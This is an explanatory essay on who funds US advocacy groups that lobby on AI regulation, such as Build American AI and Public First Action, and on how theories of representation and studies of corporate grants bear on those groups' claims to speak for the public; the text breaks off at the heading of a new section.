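# Who Pays AI Advocacy Groups, and Whom They Can Claim to Speak For

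## The organizations, their funders and the claims they make

Many organizations in the United States try to shape AI law, and many of them say they act for the public, parents, workers or people who use AI products. Much of their money comes from AI companies, those companies' investors and staff, and foundations. People now dispute whether this funding weakens the organizations' claims to act for these groups.

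In 2026, two nonprofits on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation made claims about public support. Build American AI, which favors light regulation, said in February that it had signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates", as Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) reported. Its known funding comes from Leading the Future, a political committee whose largest donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. Public First Action, which campaigns for stricter rules, said it was "working to elevate the American public's call for AI safeguards", in a statement published in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Its largest known donor is Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Anthropic (2026) said it had given $40 million and barred the use of that money in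 elections. Both nonprofits can legally keep their other donors' names private.

Both groups have some evidence for their claims. Build American AI has a list of names, and Public First Action can cite opinion polls. When Anthropic (2026) made its first gift to Public First Action, it cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. But people who answer a poll have not asked anyone to speak for them, and entering an address in a web form is only slightly closer to such a request.

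### Four terms

An advocacy organization is any group outside government that tries to change policy or public opinion. It has representative standing if it is entitled to be heard as the voice of people beyond its staff and donors. Many advocacy organizations don't have this standing and don't need it. For example, an institute that publishes a study of chip exports wants readers to judge the study. Standing starts to matter when a group uses the people it claims to represent as part of its argument.

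Astroturfing means presenting sponsored activity as spontaneous support from ordinary people. The word plays on "grassroots" because AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass, which came into use in the 1960s at the Astrodome in Houston. Popik, in *Astroturf (Astroturfing)*, traces the political sense to August 1985, when Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas received a large volume of cards and letters about insurance provisions. He said that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, and that "this is generated mail." Such mail can come from real people who do not share the sponsor's view. The next year, the Distilled Spirits Council, a trade association, ran newspaper advertisements with coupons for readers to send in against higher liquor taxes. Bentsen's office received 190 coupons, and by his account a third of the senders had altered them to support the tax.

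By 1994 the term had reached the Senate floor, where Senator Levin, during debate on a lobbying disclosure bill, described "rent-a-firestorm" campaigns by paid lobbyists, which some people called astroturf lobbying (Congressional Record, 1994). Scholars still disagree about exactly what counts as astroturfing. *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026), an article in the *International Journal of Communication*, found so much variation in the literature that it proposes a matrix to organize the different usages. Its own definition requires the sponsor to imitate the authenticity that people normally attribute to citizens working together of their own accord, so a sponsor's money alone does not make a campaign astroturf.

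A front group is an organization that appears independent but was created or is controlled by a sponsor it does not clearly disclose. The standard example is the National Smokers Alliance, which a public relations firm set up in 1993 with money from the tobacco company Philip Morris. Build American AI is a less clear case. Its parent was publicly known at its launch, when Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* called it an offshoot of Leading the Future and quoted that committee's two heads on its plans. But someone who sees only its advertisements may not know about this connection.

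### Charities, social welfare groups and super PACs

US tax law sorts nonprofits by the paragraph of the tax code that exempts them. The best known, 501(c)(3), covers charities, including most research institutes and foundations. Donors can deduct their gifts. In return, a charity may take no part in election campaigns and may lobby only within limits, as *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) explains. Some charities choose to measure those limits by a formula. Each year they may spend on lobbying, free of tax, 20% of their first $500,000 of expenditure, 15% of the second $500,000, 10% of the third and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity reaches that ceiling when its annual spending reaches $17 million.

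The allowance includes a smaller one, a quarter of its size, for "grassroots lobbying". In tax law the phrase means any appeal to the general public about legislation, regardless of who wrote it or how much it cost. Political professionals use "grassroots" about as loosely, though to most newspaper readers the word suggests that nobody paid. When Build American AI announced a campaign in favor of data centers, its budget had a line for "grassroots engagement" next to the one for paid advertising, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

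Build American AI and Public First Action are both 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organizations, a form that lets groups lobby without a limit. The IRS, the US tax agency, allows such a group to make lobbying its primary activity and to do some election work, as long as election work is not its main activity. The group generally does not have to name its donors publicly. It must benefit the community at large, but it does not have to consult the community. The IRS gives the example that a group formed to represent the tenants of one apartment complex does not qualify, while a group promoting the legal rights of all tenants in a community may. Yet the first group has identifiable members who could instruct it, while the second may have none.

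Labor unions, under 501(c)(5), and trade associations, under 501(c)(6), have much the same freedom to lobby and campaign.

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against federal candidates, provided that it works independently of them. Super PACs grew out of court decisions in and after 2010. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that these filings do not always reveal the original source of the money. If a 501(c)(4) nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public may see the nonprofit's name but not the names of its donors. People call such spending dark money.

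### What the organizations claim to be

A group's legal form is a poor guide to whom it can speak for, so it helps to look at what each group says about itself.

Membership organizations make the most direct claim to speak for people. In testimony to a House committee, Branch (2025) said that Public Citizen, a consumer group, had more than one million members and supporters. Those terms cover people with very different ties to a group, from those who pay dues to those on a mailing list. Unions have a stronger basis for claiming to speak for their members, who pay dues and elect officers accountable to them.

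Other groups speak about a class of affected people who need not have joined anything. Guardrails Alliance's *Who we are* describes the group, which wants to curb the power of AI companies, as a body of workers, organizers, policy experts and "everyday people," and counts worried parents and union members in the group's coalition. Petitions are the usual evidence for such claims. In June 2025 several nonprofits opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Their announcement, Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*, treated the signers as the people senators serve. One of those nonprofits was Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president, Brad Carson, later co-founded Public First Action. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* has since promoted another petition,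 with 25,000 signatures, as a "grassroots effort." Build American AI also uses the word "grassroots," and both uses raise the question of how the organizers found the signers and what they told them.

Expert institutes ask people to trust their knowledge. The Foundation for American Innovation, for instance, lists major supporters such as the Bradley and Hewlett foundations and lets its staff disagree with one another in public.

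Trade associations openly speak for businesses. Leading the Future is a super PAC, but it made a similar claim when it started. Its launch release, published by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), promised a "political and policy center of gravity for the AI industry". There is little to object to in its claim to speak for the industry, because the industry was funding it. The problem arises when the same money supports an offshoot that cites half a million citizens as evidence of its standing.

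The Pro-Human AI Coalition makes the widest claim in its slogan, "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition." The coalition has more than 50 member organizations. Its steering committee includes the philanthropic group Omidyar; the Future of Life Institute, which works on severe risks from AI; and Project Liberty, a venture of the businessman Frank McCourt.

### Two coalitions, with AI money in both

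The light-regulation coalition formed around Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. Its affiliates are Think Big for Democrats, American Mission for Republicans, and Build American AI. Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of a tracker of political money, describes the group's chief aim as a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules. Its supporters argue that regulation protects established companies and helps China, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups and their backers.

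The pro-regulation coalition seeks binding safeguards. The Public First network is at its center and began a few months later as a counterweight. It consists of Public First Action and three super PACs, one bipartisan and one for each party. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the network. Anthropic cited several policies as reasons for its first gift, including transparency duties for developers of the most powerful models, export controls on chips and keeping state laws in place unless Congress passes something stronger.

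It would be easy to read this as industry against public. The donors do not fit that reading.

| Who gives | Against strict or state-level rules | For binding safeguards | Outside both coalitions | Named by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Perplexity, to Leading the Future; Meta, to its own super PACs | Anthropic, to Public First Action | | Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* |
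| Investors and founders | Andreessen, Horowitz, Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, to Leading the Future | Chris Larsen of the cryptocurrency firm Ripple, to You Can Push Back | | Gage; Axios |
| Company executives and staff | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, to Leading the Future | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and researchers, to Public First's super PACs; Anthropic and OpenAI staff, to Dream NYC | AI-industry employees, to Guardrails Alliance | Gage |
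| Unions | | | Two teachers' and professors' unions, to Guardrails Alliance | Gage |

The table includes no small donors. Some may exist, since lists of leading donors would not show them, but Build American AI says its supporters do not donate.

Brockman, OpenAI's president, donates in a personal capacity, and the company says it is staying out of the midterm elections. Some OpenAI employees have funded a group on the opposite side from Brockman. Employees' donations are weak evidence of what their company wants, and a president's are stronger evidence, but neither is the same as a donation from the company.

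Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calls all these donors "Big AI" and describes them as a very small group with a financial stake in how the government regulates them. The Center campaigns for limits on political money, so the grouping suits its case, but the shared stake is real. The label obscures the fact that the two networks fight each other. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) counted $21.3 million that they spent for or against a single candidate in a New York primary.

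Whether Anthropic's money serves the public or Anthropic is a harder question. The company says that the policies it supports would bring more scrutiny to firms like itself. Critics reply, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, that those policies would benefit its business. One way this could happen is that a large company can afford compliance work that a small competitor cannot. Anthropic's answer is that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. That would spare small firms, but not a new rival trying to reach the frontier. In any case, Public First Action has described its fight as one against "Big Tech", and Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* pointed out that its only disclosed donor was then a technology company worth $380 billion. (Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that has taken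 money from safety-focused foundations, which makes its criticism of this side more telling.)

### Groups in neither coalition

AI ethics groups work mostly on harms they already see, such as surveillance, bad working conditions and pollution from data centers. In 2025 some of them joined unions and community organizations behind a People's AI Action Plan, a reply to the Trump administration's plan. Signers include the AI Now Institute, a research body, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Writers Guild of America East. In the plan's mission statement, posted on AI Now's site, they demand that AI deliver "first and foremost for the American people" and attack lobbyists for Big Tech and Big Oil. These groups want binding rules too. Public Citizen has shared a petition with Americans for Responsible Innovation, and they are allies on particular bills. Gage finds no election spending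 by the AI ethics groups.

Populist groups object to who controls the technology. Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI-industry money politically toxic. That aim appears to cover Anthropic's millions as well as Andreessen's, though the group accepts gifts from people who work in the industry. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* reports that Humans First, a group on the populist right, organized a letter urging a mandatory government review of the most powerful models. More than 60 people affiliated with President Trump signed it, including his former adviser Steve Bannon. AI safety groups ask for something similar, but for different reasons and on behalf of different people.

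Alliance for a Better Future is hard to classify. Fox News presented it as a conservative group that would elevate "the voices of concerned parents and workers", with people from the Heritage Foundation and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation on its policy council. An article for the group in the Washington Examiner said Silicon Valley's values are often at odds with those of everyday Americans. Yet Gage lists it as an ally of Leading the Future and calls it "pro-AI". Both accounts could be accurate if the group criticizes technology companies over children and still backs candidates the industry likes. The group's own description isn't enough to settle this, and a list of its donors would help more.

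## When money weakens a claim to speak for others

Money can weaken a group's claim to speak for others only if that claim had some basis to begin with. A list of donors doesn't show whether it did.

In 2000 *The Economist* wrote about the activists who had shut down trade talks in Seattle and the charities that governments were consulting on debt relief. It asked, "Who elected Oxfam?", and took the answer to be obvious. Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* treats this as a real question. One of her cases is Martin Luther King Jr. His congregation and other activists encouraged him to lead, but he spoke for far more people than that. No electorate had chosen him, so he would have had no standing as a representative if elections were the only source of it.

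### What can support the claim

Most of the theory starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which holds that representing people means acting in their interest and in a way that responds to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* traces the debate that followed, in which three kinds of support for a claim to speak for others recur. Authorization is the process by which people give someone the role of speaking for them. Accountability is their power to punish or remove that person and, in a weaker sense, the person's duty to explain what they did and why. Responsiveness is how closely the person's actions follow what people want, or what is good for them.

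A group can have one of these without the others. Union members may elect a president, keep the power to vote her out, and still get a bad contract from her. A refugee charity may win what refugees need even though no refugee helped choose its director.

Responsiveness can also mean either following parents' wishes or serving their interests. A group that claims to serve their interests can use that claim to answer any poll in which parents disagree with it. Theorists call a representative who follows instructions a delegate and one who follows her own judgment a trustee. On technical questions most advocacy groups have to be trustees, since few parents hold a view on how a state should define a chatbot. But parents have to trust a trustee more than a delegate, so it matters more who pays her.

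Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, argues that, in practice, unelected people become spokespersons because audiences treat them as such. In 1895 Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, introduced Booker T. Washington to a crowd in Atlanta as a representative of Black Americans. Washington then made promises and concessions on their behalf. Presidents later sought his advice on race relations, and even W. E. B. Du Bois, one of his most persistent critics, acknowledged that the country treated him as the spokesman for Black Americans. A committee chair who invites a group to give "the parents' view" of AI does what Bullock did. The invitation gives the group influence, but it isn't evidence that parents would have chosen the group to speak for them.

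Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, goes further and treats representation as something people claim and others accept or reject. In his scheme, a maker presents to an audience a subject who stands for an object. The object is a depiction of real people, and it may be inaccurate. Build American AI's list of "grassroots advocates" fits this scheme. The people on the list are the subject, the object is presumably a public that wants more AI and lighter rules, and the audience is lawmakers. The maker is the group or, arguably, the super PAC that funds it. Separating the maker from the subject is useful because a spokesperson's audience can easily forget that someone else may have created the spokesperson's role.

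In a later book, from 2010, Saward proposed testing a claim by whether the appropriate people accept it under reasonable conditions of judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thought a claimant gains credibility by "owing nothing troubling in terms of money or backing to others." However, his wording concerns how independent a claimant looks, and a front group that hides its sponsor well looks very independent. The acceptance test has to address this problem, because people who don't know who is paying are not judging under reasonable conditions.

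Montanaro separates the people a group claims to represent from the people who can authorize it and hold it to account. The musician Bono, for example, claims to speak for Africans affected by debt, AIDS and trade policy, but the people who authorize him are the more than seven million members of ONE, an organization he co-founded. If few of those members are the Africans he claims to speak for, Montanaro thinks it fair to ask whether the relationship is paternalistic, though the work may still do Africans good. She also warns that a group's sense of duty can gradually shift toward its donors. Readers can apply her distinction to funding by checking whether a group's money comes from the people it claims to represent.

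Large, scattered groups such as parents or chatbot users can't easily hold elections. Salkin thinks that unelected representatives can partly make up for this if they consult people, explain what they are doing, invite criticism and train possible successors, so that the group doesn't depend on one spokesperson. She asks them to make their best efforts at this. The organizers of the 1955 bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, could not ask all of the roughly 40,000 Black residents who rode the buses, so they consulted community leaders, and King later drove through the streets to see how many riders had stayed away. Young children can't state their political interests, so Salkin would have their representatives consult people close to the children. She is writing about oppressed and marginalized groups, and these duties may be lighter for someone who speaks for software firms.

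### Accountability moves to the donor

Funders can hold an organization accountable by limiting or withholding its budget. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane call this "fiscal accountability" and list it among the ways to restrain international organizations. But when a group that speaks for parents lives on grants, the people with the most reliable way to discipline it may not be parents. A donor who disagrees with the group can withdraw the money that pays its staff, which is a stronger sanction than a parent unsubscribing from its mailing list.

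Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, calls the general problem "dependence corruption," which occurs when an institution comes to depend on someone other than those it was supposed to depend on. His main case is Congress. In *The Founders versus Funders*, he told senators that the framers had designed Congress to be "dependent upon the People alone" and that it now also depended on campaign funders. He made clear that he wasn't talking about bribery.

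Advocacy groups have no constitution that specifies whom they should depend on, so the standard has to come from the group's own claim. A group that says it speaks for parents should depend on parents. An institute that only publishes studies has made no such claim, so a foundation that pays for all of its work has not corrupted this kind of dependence, though the arrangement may have other problems.

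In *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, a review of the field, Thompson (2018) credits Lessig's idea with simplicity, because contribution records show the dependence directly and nobody has to trace its effect on a decision. But the idea is also too simple, because people can gain influence over those who don't depend on them. Thompson's example is a lobbyist who travels with a politician but never gives to the campaign. Similarly, a group with 15 modest funders may not depend on any one of them, but if all 15 take advice from the same few people, taking some positions could still cost the group most of its income.

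Other comparisons in Thompson's review suggest which funding arrangements to avoid. Drug research needs money, but the money doesn't have to come directly from drug companies. An auditor needs fees, but they should not all come from one company that it audits. Advocacy groups also need money, so a complaint about their funding is more useful if it includes an alternative.

### The donor chooses the subject

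A donor can change what a group works on without changing its opinions. Suppose the members of a parents' group worry about both explicit images and the data that schools collect, and the staff accept $300,000 from a foundation for work on explicit images. Everything they publish that year is sincere, and most members agree with it. But by the end of the year, lawmakers have the impression that parents care about explicit images and not much about school data.

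Suzanne Dovi, a political theorist, describes representation as a filter that makes some views present in politics and others absent. The absences are hard to notice because there is no statement to criticize. Thompson reports something similar in Congress. Large donors get more access, although studies have generally found no significant link between contributions and roll-call votes, partly because most donors give to politicians who already agree with them.

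Funding may be especially likely to weaken a group's claim to speak for ordinary people. *Resources and Agendas*, which builds on the political scientist Jack Walker's work on interest groups, notes that citizens' groups rely disproportionately on individual donors and foundations, and that how a group starts and stays funded shapes its later strategy.

Some of this is a selection effect, because donors pick groups that already share their views. Jane Mansbridge, another theorist of representation, has described two ways to get faithful service from an agent. You can watch the agent and punish lapses, or you can choose an agent who already wants what you want. She was writing about voters and politicians, but the second method also describes many grants. It explains how the staff of a funded group can truthfully say that no donor ever told them what to write. But if the group claims to speak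 for parents, it was the donors who chose it, not the parents. How often grants also change what groups say has to be measured.

### The audience does not know who is speaking

Concealed funding can mislead both lawmakers and supporters. Lawmakers may take a sponsor's message for a spontaneous one and give it weight they would not give the sponsor. Supporters may lend their names to something they would have refused had they known who was behind it. Misleading supporters is more serious because it undermines the group's authorization to speak for them. A petition signed under a false impression is poor evidence of what the signers want, even if every signature is real.

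Disclosure can repair this kind of damage, at least if it reaches people before they sign, but it can't remove a group's dependence on donors or broaden a narrowed agenda. A group may name its funder on every page and still need the money too much to disagree with the funder.

Warren (2004), in *What Does Corruption Mean in a Democracy?*, defines political corruption as "duplicitous exclusion". He thinks the usual definition, in which an official breaks rules for private gain, works for bureaucracies but fits politics badly. On his view, everyone whom a decision could affect should have a chance to influence it, in proportion to what they have at stake. Corruption occurs when people profess to accept this principle but shut others out anyway, in a way that benefits themselves and harms those excluded. A company that says "let the people decide" and then pays to manufacture that decision would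 be a clear case. Thompson objects that a theory built around hypocrisy misses most of the problem, because much institutional corruption happens in the open and involves people who mean well.

### Wealth buys a louder voice

Even if every group is honest and none bends to its donors, wealthy people can still decide which groups exist and how many people hear them. Warren's principle allows unequal influence, and a company that a law would put out of business has a great deal at stake. But it is hard to think of a measure of stake by which a few investors and founders deserve more say over AI law than all the country's parents.

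Two books apply this worry to philanthropy. In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich argues that large foundations turn private wealth into public influence with help from tax relief, and that outsiders have few ways to hold them to account. He defends foundations on one ground, that they can pay for long, risky experiments that governments and markets avoid. Emma Saunders-Hastings, in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), is more concerned with the relationship a gift creates. A donor can help people and still leave them subject to the donor's judgment about what they need.

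Unlike the other kinds of damage, unequal voice is a problem of the whole field. A parents' group with real members keeps its standing with them when a rich donor buys it advertising, but lawmakers then hear from those parents far more often than from other parents. The group can't fix this by behaving better, and a critic who blames only one group should explain why the same complaint doesn't apply to that group's opponents.

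### In defense of outside money

Defenders of funded groups often reply, rightly, that an argument isn't false just because of who paid for it. Critics of AI groups often ignore this. If a company-funded paper argues that a licensing rule would keep out small developers, a reader can examine the argument, and the company's motives don't change the cost of a license.

A reader can check an argument by thinking it through, whoever paid for it, but "Parents want this law" is testimony about other people. Anyone who accepts it is trusting the speaker to have asked parents and reported their answers fairly, and the speaker's funding is relevant to that trust. Funding also affects which arguments get made, so a reader who checks ten papers from one side and finds them all sound still learns nothing about the papers that no one funded.

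A second defense is that scattered interests rarely organize without help. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a chatbot safety rule is worth $5 a year to each of 30 million parents, or $150 million in total, and would cost one company $50 million. The rule is worth having, but each parent gets the $5 whether or not she helps to win it, so each has reason to leave the work to others. No parent acting for herself would spend more than $5, while the company has good reason to spend millions to stop the rule. Without outside money, Congress may hear only from the company.

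For *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, Walker (1983) sent questionnaires to 913 groups listed in a Washington directory and received 564 usable replies. He found that many groups relied on patrons, and concluded that groups' creation and survival depended more on money from outside their membership than on leaders' skill in attracting members. *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* later tested that conclusion with a survey of founders and rejected any strong version of it. Many public interest groups had formed at the request of patrons, but independent founders had started most of them.

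The two findings are compatible, because a founder who starts alone may need a patron to keep going. Both surveys also miss groups that never formed, perhaps because they lacked money.

If patronage is this common, outside funding alone can't destroy a group's standing. Otherwise, only companies, unions and the few causes whose supporters pay dues could claim to speak for others. Montanaro argues that self-appointed representatives can help democracy by speaking for people whom elected bodies neglect, and can harm it by amplifying people whom those bodies already serve well. So the patronage defense is strongest for groups that speak for people with little power. Even then, it explains only why a group needed a patron, not whether the group consulted anyone after it was funded.

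### Experts and representatives

People can deserve a hearing because they know something or because others have chosen them as representatives. An expert needs evidence and methods that others can examine. She doesn't need supporters, because having more of them would not make her right. Her funding is a reason to check her work more closely, but good work can pass that check.

A representative may know very little about the technology, because her standing comes from her relationship with the people she speaks for. Her donors can damage that relationship even if everything she says is true.

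Problems start when someone who has earned one kind of standing uses it as if it were the other. A researcher who has studied chatbots for ten years has no special knowledge of what parents want, unless she has also studied parents. Audiences encourage this confusion. In later work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Salkin points out that audiences can turn people into representatives against their will or without their knowledge. A reporter who quotes a child psychologist as the voice of worried parents may be doing this to her. Salkin would also require audiences, before they treat anyone as a spokesperson, to have reason to believe that the person knows enough, is willing, and has the group's authorization.

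### Do motives matter?

Andreessen stands to make money from light regulation, while a foundation that fears catastrophe from AI generally does not make money from strict regulation. Many people feel that this puts the two in different moral categories, and they are partly right. A commercial donor's interest gives a reason to expect bias in a known direction, whatever the evidence is. Warren's definition of corruption also requires that it benefit the people inside and harm those they exclude, which is easier to apply to a donor who profits than to one who doesn't.

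But the difference between company and foundation funding matters less when the subject is representation. Thompson argues that institutional corruption needs no bad motive, only an arrangement that tends to undermine an institution's legitimate procedures. By the same reasoning, a foundation's sincere beliefs don't remove the problem, because it canill drop a group that changes its mind, just as a company can, or fund work on one subject and not another. A foundation may even give a group less room to compromise, since a company might accept a deal that protects most of its profits, while a donor who believes that lives depend on the outcome has less reason to settle.

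Many donors in this field have both a financial interest in AI and concerns about it. An AI company's employee may own its shares and also fear what the technology could do, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each motive matters. So a donor's commercial stake is a good reason to check a group's factual claims more carefully, but the group's claim to speak for parents depends more on whether the donor is a parent and what the donor can do if the group disobeys.

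### One statement from four speakers

An advocacy group might say, "Companion chatbots harm some teenagers, and parents want Congress to require age checks." (Companion chatbots are programs designed to act as a friend or romantic partner.) The first half of the statement is about evidence, and the second is about what other people want.

A coalition funded by AI companies makes the statement first. Its admission that chatbots do harm deserves some attention because it seems to go against its sponsors' interests, but a careful reader would check whether it does. If the sponsors sell no companion chatbots, or already have an age-check system that smaller rivals would have to buy, the admission does little to hurt their business. The coalition has no standing of its own to say what parents want. It could cite survey results or parents who joined knowing who funded it, and that evidence would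 be judged on its merits.

A research institute with a grant from a safety-focused foundation makes the same statement. Its studies have to support the claim about harm, and the grant is a reason to ask whether it also looked for teenagers whom the chatbots had helped. It is in no better position than the coalition to speak for parents unless it has surveyed them. If it hasn't, it can drop the claim about parents, which it had no grounds to make.

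The next group is a parents' group that is funded by annual dues of $40 and elects its board. Its members can describe what happened to their own children, but the group has no special authority on how common such harm is. It has the best claim of the four to speak on age checks, provided that it asked its members, which dues alone don't guarantee. Even then, it can speak only for its members, not for parents in general, because people who pay to join such a group are probably more worried than those who don't. As Iris Marion Young warned, one person who speaks for many also tends to leave some of them out. For example, the group may end up speaking for a mother whose isolated son seems to benefit from talking to a chatbot every evening.

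The fourth speaker is a psychologist who treats teenagers and has no institutional backing. If she has good data, her claims about harm may deserve more weight than those of the other three speakers, but her view of what parents want is just one citizen's opinion. If she consults for a chatbot company, she should say so.

None of the four gains or loses standing on the whole sentence at once. The coalition and the institute take different kinds of money, but both lack standing on the second half because no parents chose them as representatives.

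### Four questions for any group

A group's bylaws usually specify who can remove its leaders. If members elect the board, the people the group speaks for have some control. If the board appoints its own successors, as the boards of many nonprofits do, control has to come from somewhere else, most likely a large donor. A self-appointing board isn't proof of bad faith, but the group should be able to describe some other way for the people it claims to speak for to correct it, such as the consultation and open criticism that Salkin recommends.

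A group's claim to speak for others is weaker if the group could not survive opposing its largest funder. The funder's share of the budget is a rough guide to this. A group that loses 8% of its income may have to cancel a project, while one that loses 70% may have to close. Build American AI's only known money comes from Leading the Future, so it is hard to see how the group could oppose that committee and survive. Outsiders can't tell what share of Public First Action's budget comes from Anthropic's gifts. A group's record is better evidence than its budget. If it has publicly fought something its main funder wanted and still kept that funder's support, that counts heavily in its favor.

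A group's claim to speak for its supporters is weaker if they didn't know who was paying for it when they signed, joined or sent the letter. A funder's name in an annual report doesn't help someone who saw only an advertisement and a form. Supporters should also have known what they were supporting. People who sign up for "American leadership in AI" have not endorsed a ban on state chatbot laws by doing so.

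A group's claim to speak for people depends partly on whether they agree with the specific position it is pressing. The poll Anthropic cited with its first gift shows that people generally want more regulation, but not which bill they would choose. Polls and membership records can both help establish agreement, though they have different weaknesses.

A group could do badly on the first three questions and still report parents' opinions accurately, as a pollster might. But it would have no authority to bargain for them. Du Bois criticized Washington partly for making concessions on behalf of Black Southerners without consulting them. If a senator offers to drop age checks from a bill in return for a duty to report injuries, the group can't learn from last month's poll whether parents would take the deal.

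## How grants change what organizations say

In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that works to widen access to housing and credit for poor and minority families. A year later both wrote to a federal bank regulator about a proposed rule that would have made lenders keep 5% of the risk on mortgages that did not meet a safety standard. Both wanted a looser standard and warned that large down payments would keep people from buying homes.

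A nonprofit and its funder may agree for reasons unrelated to the grant. A nonprofit that wants poor families to get mortgages has its own reasons to oppose a 20% down payment requirement, and a bank looking for allies would pick such a nonprofit to fund. This is a selection effect. An influence effect occurs when a group changes what it says, or what it keeps quiet about, because of its funding.

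Both effects leave funder and grantee in agreement, so agreement alone can't show which one caused it. Suppose 100 nonprofits work on mortgage lending and 30 of them oppose a rule. If a bank that also opposes the rule gives grants to 20 of those 30, all of its grantees will agree with it, even though the grants changed no one's position. To find an influence effect, researchers have to know what a group would have said without the money. They can't observe that directly, but they can compare what the same group said in years with and without a grant.

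### Grants and comments on federal rules

*Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by the economists Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, makes this comparison for large US companies and is the source of the Greenlining example. Federal agencies must publish most proposed rules, accept comments from anyone, usually for 30 to 60 days, and consider them before issuing a final rule. The comments are public, and the economists collected 981,232 that organizations filed from 2003 through 2016. They matched these with tax forms on which company foundations list their grants above $5,000. The sample had 892 companies that had at some time been in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500 and had commented at least once, and about 11,000 nonprofits that had commented and taken money from company foundations.

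They then paired every company with every nonprofit and checked, year by year, whether the two had commented on the same rule. Most nonprofits have no interest in most companies' business, so this almost never happens by chance, and the rate was 0.175%. The rate was 1.167 percentage points higher when the nonprofit had received a grant from the company in the same year or the year before.

Much of that gap comes from interests that a company and a nonprofit share year after year. The foundation of Bayer, a drug company, is likely to support health charities, and Bayer and health charities both comment on health rules. To remove the effect of these lasting shared interests, the economists compared each pair with itself over time. Just after a grant, the two were more likely than usual to comment on the same rule, by 0.133 points, or 76% of the average rate. The increase was 46% in a stricter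 version that also accounted for years in which a company or nonprofit was unusually active. In that version, grants made in the year after the comments showed no such link, so the increase did not simply reflect the pairs' interests growing more alike over time.

Almost nine-tenths of the original gap disappears when each company-nonprofit pair is compared only with itself over time. That drop can't all be attributed to selection. When a company gives the same nonprofit the same sum every year, there is no before and after to compare, so the comparison also leaves out any steady influence the company has.

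### Measuring whether two comments are alike

Two groups can comment on the same rule and take opposite sides, so Bertrand and colleagues also compared the wording. Their measure turns each comment into a list of numbers based on the words in it, and takes the cosine of the angle between two lists, A and B:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two numbers for each word and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. With plain word counts, the score is 1 when two comments use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 when they share no words.

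Here is an invented case with only three words.

| Comment | "borrowers" | "costs" | "risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Nonprofit, before a grant | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Nonprofit, after a grant | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Each list has a length of 5, which for the company is the square root of 16 + 9. The company and the nonprofit's earlier comment share only "borrowers", so the top of the fraction is 4 × 3 = 12 and the score is 12/25, or 0.48. For the later comment, the top is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, and the score rises to 0.96. A comment twice as long with the same mix of words would also score 0.96, so a bank's 80-page filing can be compared with a charity's three-page one.

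The real measure gives extra weight to words that few comments contain. It also uses latent semantic analysis, which detects which words tend to occur in the same documents, so a comment about "mortgages" can count as similar to one about "home loans".

When a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule, their wording was more similar by 4.7% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the similarity scores spread) if a recent grant linked them. That figure could still reflect selection, since companies may fund nonprofits that already agree with them. Comparing each pair with itself over time gave 6.1%, but that estimate is uncertain. It is significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%, and the usual margin of error runs from just below zero to about 13%. It is also small. If the scores follow a bell curve, it would move a pair from the middle of the ranking to about the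 52nd percentile.

Companies might simply give when a topic comes up on which the nonprofit happens to agree with them. To test this, the economists compared comments within groups that shared an agency, an industry and a type of nonprofit. The difference shrank to 3.2% and was again significant only at the 10% level.

Word counts are also a poor way to distinguish agreement from argument. "This rule will raise costs for borrowers" and "this rule will not raise costs for borrowers" would score almost 1. The economists therefore scored how negative each comment was, using a list of negative words built for financial documents, and checked whether grants brought companies and nonprofits closer in tone. They found no relationship in either direction. They reasonably take this as evidence that grantees were not using their donors' vocabulary to argue against them, but the test also provides no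 evidence that grantees moved toward their donors' side. The evidence that grants affect which rules nonprofits comment on is much stronger than the evidence that grants change what the comments contain.

### What the agencies wrote

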